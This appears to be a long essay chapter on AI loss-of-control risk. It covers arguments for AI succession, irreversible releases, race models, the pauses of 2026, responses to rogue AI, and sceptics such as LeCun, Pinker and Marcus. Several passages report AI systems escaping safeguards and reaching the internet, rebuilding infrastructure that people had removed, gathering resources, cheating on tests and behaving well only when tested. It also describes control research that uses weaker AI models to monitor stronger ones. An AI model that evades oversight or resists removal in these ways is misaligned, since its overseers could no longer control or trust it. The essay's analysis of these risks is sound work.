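Some people think that humans should not try to stay in charge. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. People would benefit from their work for a time, and then the robots would go their own way while humans, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He didn't see this as a tragedy, because the robots would carry what people had begun much further.

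Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has argued for succession more directly. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He therefore thinks succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable, and he encourages people to take pride in it. He has also asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

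If machines had experiences and projects as rich as human ones, not being human would be a poor reason to control them forever. But respecting them doesn't require people to give up their own claims. Sharing the world with such machines is different from being replaced by them, and most of the eight billion people who would be replaced have never been asked whether they would accept it.

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable is also weaker than it looks. The lack of a single authority makes succession hard to prevent, but countries without a common government have agreed to limit some dangerous technologies. And the most intelligent animals do not always hold the most power, as the dinosaurs' long dominance illustrates. Even if succession were inevitable, it would not necessarily be good, and people might still influence when and how it happened.

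The comparison with children assumes that the successors would inherit something worth passing on. Parents usually have years to influence their children, and they would die anyway. Competition between companies would select machines for profit and influence, and the machines selected might not be kind, curious or even conscious. Bostrom imagined an economy that kept growing after nobody was left to experience anything, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so people could hand over the world to machines they wrongly believed to be conscious, and there might be nobody left to discover the mistake.

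## Whether a dangerous release could be undone

Handing power to the wrong machines would be a smaller mistake if people could take it back, but the fifth step of the argument is that they could not. Writers often illustrate this step with Pandora's jar, from which all the evils escaped together. But an AI company can release ideas, computer files, services that people come to rely on and perhaps one day a system that resists removal, and these releases become irreversible at different times and for different reasons.

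### What exactly becomes irreversible

Published knowledge is the hardest to take back, though Joy's claim that ideas can't be put back has a partial exception. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found that bomb designers learned much of their skill from colleagues rather than documents. They argued that the skill could die out if nobody designed bombs for a generation. This is less likely with AI, because researchers write most of their methods down as code, which runs equally well for someone who doesn't understand it. A government that wanted to undo the effects of publication would have to control something people need to use the knowledge. For the largest models that means advanced chips, which governments can count, track and try to keep from smugglers. This control weakens as better methods achieve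 the same result with fewer chips.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to keep the methods secret. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take months, possibly 6 to 12, and admitted that his view is not widely held.

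The weights of a trained model are its parameters, stored as files. While a company runs a model only on its own computers, it can change or withdraw it in an afternoon. Once the weights are public, a website can take the files down, but nobody can delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with the hardware can also train the safeguards away. People may still be able to remove the danger without removing the model. A model that is good at finding flaws in software does most of its harm before programmers repair those flaws, and it can help repair them. Defences against an engineered disease take far longer to build, so the leak of a model with dangerous biological skills would be much closer to irreversible.

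Dependence on AI can build up gradually, with no single moment of release. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Technicians could repair the damage because they had a working version and knew how to restore it. A society that had relied on AI for 20 years might have no working alternative and no one who knew how to bring it back. If a profession stopped training recruits and a fortieth of its original members retired each year, half would be gone after 20 years, and the rest would have to teach their replacements as well as do the work. People can prevent dependence from becoming irreversible by keeping some staff and older equipment in use, but they have to pay for this while it still looks wasteful.

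If an escaped system resists removal, the first days matter most. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period when the system still relies on computers that people can identify. Later it might have copies in many places, including dormant ones that start up again when people become less watchful. A system can also rebuild what people remove, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board.

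### How much time a restriction buys

If the best closed models become dangerous, governments can restrict who uses them, but this helps only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure this lag for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months when the open-weight model had to have a higher score.

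The true gap may be larger than Epoch's four months, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.

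Restricting closed models therefore gains four to eight months. That is enough time to repair a good deal of important software, and roughly as long as Christiano thinks companies need to secure their systems, but much too short to negotiate most treaties. A law that also covered open-weight models would gain more time, but the strongest open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies, which American law can't directly reach.

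These figures come from a period when closed models kept improving, so developers of open-weight models always had something better to imitate. If the leading developers paused, the others would probably catch up within months and then find it harder to go further. A pause might therefore slow everyone, though nobody has measured how much.

### Why developers might release against their own judgement

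Suppose two companies each have a model that they think needs more testing. The market is worth 10 units to them in total. If both wait or both release early, they share it equally, but if only one releases early, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each early release also creates a risk of disaster that costs each company 2 units on average. Company A's result comes first in each cell:

| | B waits | B releases early |
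|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| A releases early | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more units by releasing early than by waiting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release early and get 1 unit each, though they would have got 5 each if both had waited.

Neither company has to be reckless or wrong about the danger to release early. Releasing early gains A 4 units of business and exposes it to 2 units of risk, and A ignores the 2 units of risk it imposes on B, as well as any harm to the public. A fine of more than 2 units for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for both. Waiting would also be better if the possible disaster were so bad that each release exposed the releasing company to more than 4 units of risk. A race of this kind therefore happens only if developers think the danger is real but modest, or expect other people to bear most of it.

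*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

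Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, but among n teams it wins only one time in n. More rivals therefore make carelessness cheaper. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1, the probability of disaster is:

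| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Teams that know more about their skill can be more dangerous. With two teams and the highest enmity in the table, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns how skilled it is, and remains 67 per cent if each also learns how skilled the other is. Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

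The model allows only one winner and leaves out laws, customers and second chances, so its percentages are not forecasts. Its result about knowledge is still a useful warning for anyone who wants outside inspectors in AI companies, because inspectors who revealed how close the rivals were could make the race worse. They could avoid this by reporting on safety measures and keeping capabilities confidential.

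### Whether people have held technologies back

Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He rejected the common objection to any restraint, that someone will build a technology if it is useful. The American decision to abandon biological weapons encouraged him, and he wanted verification and a code of conduct for scientists. No government took up the proposal, and research continued in all three fields. But scientists and governments have restrained narrower kinds of work, with mixed success.

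In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and they did. The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced this moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same funder, and companies had little at stake. The moratorium also lasted less than a year and gave scientists a way to resume. Regulators relaxed the rules after the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

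The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat for more than a decade. Most other countries seem to have kept to the treaty, partly because such weapons are unreliable and can infect the side that uses them.

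Human germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy before scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway and announced the birth of twin girls in 2018. A court sent him to prison for three years, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. Holding back required little sacrifice, because most couples who carry an inherited disease can avoid passing it on by having doctors select a healthy embryo.

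Restraint has therefore held best when few people could do the work, they gave up little by stopping, and others could detect violations. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and their data centres are too big to hide. But these companies would give up enormous income by stopping, and their governments might give up military power. A limit on the largest training runs would have some of the advantages of the 1974 moratorium. A ban on research into better algorithms would have the main weakness of the weapons convention, because outsiders can't see improvements in algorithms.

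### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The payoff table would predict this, since a company that is far ahead loses least by waiting.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made restraint in AI development more popular. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies also asked governments to "pace" development. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accepted that the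 evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities.

OpenAI went further that month by pausing the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

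Governments mostly talked. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so companies face no fine for breaking it, but honest auditors could show each company whether the others were complying. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September. According to Common Dreams, it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new agency to oversee AI.

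On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the pause if security was still not good enough in January.

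Six weeks is about half the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons, so the delay matters more for the repairs it allows than for the progress it prevents. Delaying the use of new models in AI research could have a larger effect. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable successors. According to the article's Chinese edition, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work, and compares the idea to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

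A compulsory wait would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time, which limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go. If each generation of models took six months, a three-month wait would cut the number of generations in three years from six to four. The real effect would be smaller, because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed each new threshold, and the first test would be whether people could see and understand what a model was doing. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently,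 so an outsider could not yet use it to hold two companies to the same limit.

The companies also differ about enforcement. Amodei asks Congress for mandatory audits and a regulator that can ban a dangerous release, while OpenAI's essay does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Both companies may need a law anyway, because competitors who simply agreed to slow down might be breaking the rules against cartels, as UA.News points out. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

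### Responding after control is lost

AI companies are building kill switches, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The hardest case is a hostile system that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) reviewed three responses the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

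None of the three global options Vermeer examined for stopping a rogue AI looked reliable. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but nobody knows how well this would work. The pulse would also wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the internet would be very hard because it has so many routes, and essential services would fail along with it. Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers, but they are speculative and might escape control themselves. Vermeer concluded that countries should plan together before a crisis, and above all prevent one. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

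Gruetzemacher covers a wider range of cases and separates those where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. In the costly cases, people would first cut the system off from the computers, networks or power it relies on. They would then have to remove what was left of it before restoring services, or it could start running again. For accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices collapse. Because a hostile system would adapt, he recommends responding to one with a series of increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher authority.

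The most drastic steps could harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders should take a step only when the incident does about as much damage as the step would. Food reserves and backup power would reduce the damage from these steps and make leaders more willing to act in time. For releases that cannot be undone, he relies on prevention, such as ensuring that people can always shut down power stations by hand, whatever the software does.

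His framework leaves out how people would detect the problem and verify what was happening. That is a large gap, because OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble in 2026 and did not understand them. The gap would be worse in a global crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players advised an American president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could choose a response.

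Preparing for failure also appeals to people who don't want to slow AI down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself resilient however the technology develops, without trying to restrict its pace. Building resilience is compatible with slowing AI down, and has the advantage that a country can begin without its rivals' consent.

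### The case against restraint

Restraint could also have effects that are hard to reverse. If only a few companies and governments may use the most capable models, they gain power over everyone else, and an agency strong enough to police AI worldwide would be difficult to abolish. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence and instead fears the people who control the technology. Open-weight models spread that power more widely and let outsiders check companies' claims. For instance, Jose and Stastny could reproduce Anthropic's findings on reward hacking because they had an open-weight model.

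Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Ng argues, according to NDTV Profit, that a company that has spent billions on training sees free models as a huge competitive threat, and so has a reason to frighten regulators into blocking them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this strategy in 2025. The November essay could add to such suspicions because it appeared 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares, and slower development might reassure investors who worry about the rising price of each new model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who rejects a slowdown, also has a commercial interest, since his company sells the chips that faster development needs.

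The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic is capturing its regulators. He argues that capture usually takes years and happens out of public view, whereas the public is watching the AI debate and mostly distrusts the industry. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to regulators to decide where the frontier begins. Where they set the threshold will matter more than anyone's motives, because a low one would burden start-ups and open-weight developers, while a high one would apply mainly to the companies that asked for the rules.

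Many opponents of a pause in the United States argue that China would use it to get ahead. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company and supports a temporary global pause, answers that China is also worried about extinction and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy. In the payoff table, a shared fear of disaster helps only if each country counts the damage as its own and can tell whether the other has stopped. Large training runs are probably visible enough to monitor, but secret work on algorithms is not.

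A pause could also do irreversible harm. Supporters of rapid development expect superintelligence to cure diseases and end scarcity, and if they are right, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

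## Reasons to expect that machines will stay under control

How much restraint is justified depends partly on whether people would keep control without it. Many researchers and executives think they would. Some expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to supervise it, or engineers to fix each failure as they have in other industries. Others expect better designs to keep AI under control, or rival systems to limit one another. If one of these arguments is wrong, the others may still hold.

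### Slow adoption and institutional control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people will put AI to use over decades, through institutions that can shape it, not that AI is unimportant.

Some who expect machines to stay under control distinguish between inventing methods, making products, first using those products and reorganising whole industries around them. Invention can be fast while reorganisation stays slow. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to stop arranging their machines around one central engine and redesign the buildings and the work. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction in an interview published in Faster,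 Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He calls the advance of the best models extraordinary but expects companies to take a long time to restructure, and he recalls that people promised driverless taxis everywhere many years ago.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives institutions time to test and restrict machines. A machine gains power only when somebody connects it to something important, and it would first have to prove itself on less important work. A machine that took its orders as literally as the paperclip-maker would fail these trials. Its owners could also limit its permissions to what the job required, record what it did and install automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They doubt that competition must weaken these controls. Uber and Cruise left the driverless-taxi business after serious accidents, while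 Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

The July break-in is a problem for this argument, because no customer had adopted the agents that carried it out. Most were copies of an unreleased model that the company was testing internally, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gave no protection. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who both worked on the paper about an intelligence explosion, say AI companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they run internally. Passengers and police can see a driverless taxi crash on a public street, but outsiders may never learn of an unsafe internal test. Early trials also do little to screen out a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

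Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with members of the *AI 2027* team, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of general intelligence. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody has solved the problem of making AI share human aims.

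Slow adoption is a good argument against rapid displacement, which requires millions of organisations to change how they work. It offers less protection against a takeover that begins inside an AI company. It would still help later, because even after machines had seized the company, armies and power stations would be running on other systems.

### Repair after each failure

Ng's comparison with aviation does not depend on slow adoption. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger boarding in 350,000 ended in death between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Safety improved through successive designs rather than a single perfect one. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. Investigators put a fuselage in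 a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue, and designers everywhere learned from the result.

Ng thinks AI is now in the middle of the same process, and NDTV Profit reports that he credited OpenAI and others with taking the security of agents much more seriously since July. LeCun is more dismissive. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that the companies had built leaky test environments because many do not understand computer security.

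The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. If engineers halved the number of failures per task each year while the number of tasks grew tenfold, failures would increase fivefold each year. Total flying accidents fell because the accident rate fell faster than passenger numbers rose, but AI use is growing much faster than air travel did.

Repairing a fault safely also requires someone to take the affected machines out of use until they are fixed. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down. Analysts at the American aviation regulator estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first. The regulator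 missed the warning even though aviation regulation was well established, there were decades of safety data, and the cause of the first crash was clear.

AI models differ from aircraft in that they may learn to pass inspections. Bacteria may be a better comparison, because a treatment that kills most of them leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Within a few years of penicillin's introduction, most staphylococci in some hospitals were resistant to it. If training against cheating similarly leaves the models that cheat undetectably, engineers will see the failure rate fall while the danger stays the same or grows.

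Ng's method works on failures that people can see and survive, and people have survived every failure so far. That is good evidence about systems like today's. Whether the method would work for systems able to take control depends partly on whether failures get worse in small steps, so that engineers can learn from the mild ones. It also depends on the pace of progress. A six-month investigation is quick enough now, but if progress became ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think possible, AI would advance as much in those six months as it now does in five years.

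### Building obedience into the design

LeCun thinks the industry is improving the wrong kind of machine. He has argued that a language model's mistakes pile up because it writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake the model can't recover from, a text of n tokens has no such mistakes with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.001, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

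The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. A model that runs its own code can see an error and go back. In Chan and colleagues' research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens per task. To complete half of such tasks without a fatal mistake, a model would have to make no more than about one per 720,000 tokens on average. Either mistakes are now very rare or models recover from most of them.

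LeCun's other reason has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its text. Much of what the child has learned about how objects move and break is hard to find in writing. Companies now train models on images and video as well. This weakens the point but doesn't remove it, because watching objects doesn't teach everything that handling them does.

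Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine with one part that predicts the results of possible actions and another that scores how bad each result would be. The machine would then search for the actions with the lowest score. Engineers would permanently fix some of the scoring rules, so that learning could not change them. A kitchen robot, for example, could have a fixed limit on how fast it moves a knife when people are near. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop systems of this kind.

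A design like this would address a weakness of language models, which acquire their tendencies during training in a form nobody can read. Engineers could at least inspect a fixed limit. But they would still have to define harm, and the machine would have to recognise it in its own predictions. Suppose the limit misses one harmful plan in 10,000. A machine that considers 100 harmful plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that the limit misses. A machine that considers a million will find about 100, and it will choose one of them if that plan does the task best. The same limit therefore protects people less as the machine becomes able to search through more plans.

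LeCun would build fixed limits into the machine, which is nearly the opposite of Russell's remedy of never letting it be certain what people value. LeCun could make obedience one of those limits, but people's safety would then depend on that limit having no gaps. His machine might still be safer than today's models, but nobody can tell until someone builds a capable one. The largest companies are putting most of their money into language models, so his design will protect people only if those models stop improving before they become dangerous, or if the companies switch to it in time.

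### Many systems in balance

A rogue AI would have to deal with other AI systems, many of which would belong to people who wanted it stopped. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker, defended this view in a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show on the dangers of AI. He called AI a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, but he doubts that the self-improvement will be very powerful, because the machines will still need new data centres and changes in the physical world take time.

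Narayanan put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", which Shapira thought no sane forecaster could defend. He also gave a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by then, so his zero depends partly on not counting that outcome as doom.

More careful versions of the argument focus on defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as software that programmers can prove correct and better protection against airborne disease. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a weak AI system could help guard a strong one. The researchers had GPT-4 write programs and try to hide flaws in some of them. The older GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each program looked, and people, who had time to check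 only a few, examined the most suspicious. Methods built on this arrangement did substantially better than simpler ones, so a guard can be useful even if it is less capable than the system it watches.

LeCun has a political reason to want many AI systems. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI.

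Rival AI systems are better protection against a takeover than against a single act of destruction. An attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance of success at each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. One success could be enough to release a disease, but a takeover would need many, and the attacker would then have to keep control against everyone trying to take it back.

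A balance between rivals also requires them to stay close in capability. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A balance that looks secure now could therefore disappear even if the lead stayed at three months.

A balance among powerful parties may not protect a weaker one. The European powers checked one another fairly well in the nineteenth century, yet at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 they agreed on rules for dividing Africa. Competing AI systems would protect humans only if some of the strongest systems reliably worked for humans. The argument is attractive mainly because this requires less than making every AI system safe, but developers would still need to know which systems they can trust.

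### Pinker, Marcus and the nearer dangers

The best-known sceptics of 2026 draw on several of these arguments. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) argues against the forecast that AI will exterminate humanity. The essay continues a quarrel with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate for money, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

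He begins with the scenario's bleaker ending, in which a machine cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027, then six weeks away, was the scenario's most likely year, though its writers' median estimates were later. The date counts against the scenario less than it seems to, because 2027 was the writers' most likely year for the decisive advance in AI, and the killing in the story happens in 2030.

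Pinker made his broader case in an open letter in September, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, he wrote, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

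Alexander is right that a vague scale can give clear answers at its extremes. Pinker's point about experiments holds even so, because a machine that beat people on every test would still have to wait for cells to grow. But such delays limit how fast machines could gain power over the physical world, not how capable they could eventually become.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* reports that Pinker admits he underestimated language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained agents seriously, and he wants careful engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. They disagree mainly about whether careful engineering can keep up with AI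 development at its present speed.

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, accepts that AI already does harm, that the leading companies suffer from hubris and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But he does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will do so soon. Even if they were, he writes, someone would have to explain how they could kill everyone, and he has never seen a sophisticated attempt to explain it. He finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak on this point and thinks such writers know nothing about how wars work.

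The RAND study of extinction supports Marcus's claim that killing everyone would be hard. But extinction requires much more than a takeover, which could leave most people alive. His argument against extinction by 2030 is strong, but it does little to rule out a loss of control in later decades.

Marcus also blames the people who warn of doom for making AI companies richer, because investors take each warning as proof that the technology is powerful. Ng has said much the same. LeCun, however, calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable because they have terrified the public. The warnings may have attracted investors and repelled customers, but neither effect is evidence of whether they are true. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects more reasonably that journalists defer to industry insiders because those insiders build the technology. Knowing how to train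 a model does not give someone special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to it.

Several specialists would rather people focus on dangers that do not require superintelligence. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises WIRED's November interviews with experts in computer security, biotechnology, economics and education. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety specialist, said that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence, while AI models in nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures. Steph Guerra of RAND feared that tools for planning experiments would reduce the time and skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen. Kapoor expected AI to give computer attackers a temporary advantage because defences take time to adapt.

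Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present systems could speed up a crisis and give leaders more information than they can judge. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues more generally that software can do terrible damage without motives. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan contrasts biological and nuclear war with extinction by AI, which he calls a "made-up risk" about as pressing as an invasion by aliens.

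These dangers compete with loss of control for attention only where they need different remedies. Keeping AI out of nuclear command, securing laboratories' models and admitting outside auditors would help with both. But a pause in the largest training runs would do little for workers whom existing software can already replace, and protecting those workers would not restrain a rogue agent. Not all of WIRED's experts wanted to set aside the fear of losing control. Bengio told the magazine that development of the most advanced systems should slow down so that society could prepare.

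### How the forecasts have fared

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting what AI would be able to do. Alexander lists doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether language models would become much more intelligent. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added a third to the two already there, and Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. A year later, GPT-4 could answer correctly. LeCun said on a podcast in January 2022 that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could answer such questions.

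Their forecasts about the use of AI have been more accurate. Mallaby observes that driverless taxis run in some cities but are nowhere near universal. LeCun's claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence remains unsettled, though the failure of his narrower predictions is a reason to trust it less. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better at forecasting events such as elections than trained people working in teams with simple tools. Alexander counts such forecasting among the skills that have improved from one generation of models to the next, but that improvement alone does not show that AI is much better than those teams.

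People who feared or expected superior machines have also been wrong about dates. In 1965 Good predicted that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity, and he expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015. In 2016 Hinton, who seven years later became one of the most prominent people warning about AI, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

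Theorists have predicted how machines would behave more accurately than when they would do so. Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable systems to gather resources for almost any task, and OpenAI's agents did so in July. Theorists also warned that machines would score well on the measure they were given without achieving its purpose, years before language models cheated on their tests.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI in a series of predicted technological catastrophes that never happened, including nuclear war, overpopulation and pollution. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates for a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about the danger, because people can only draw up such a list if their civilisation has survived, even if it survived by luck. Palladium acknowledges that each prediction should be examined separately.

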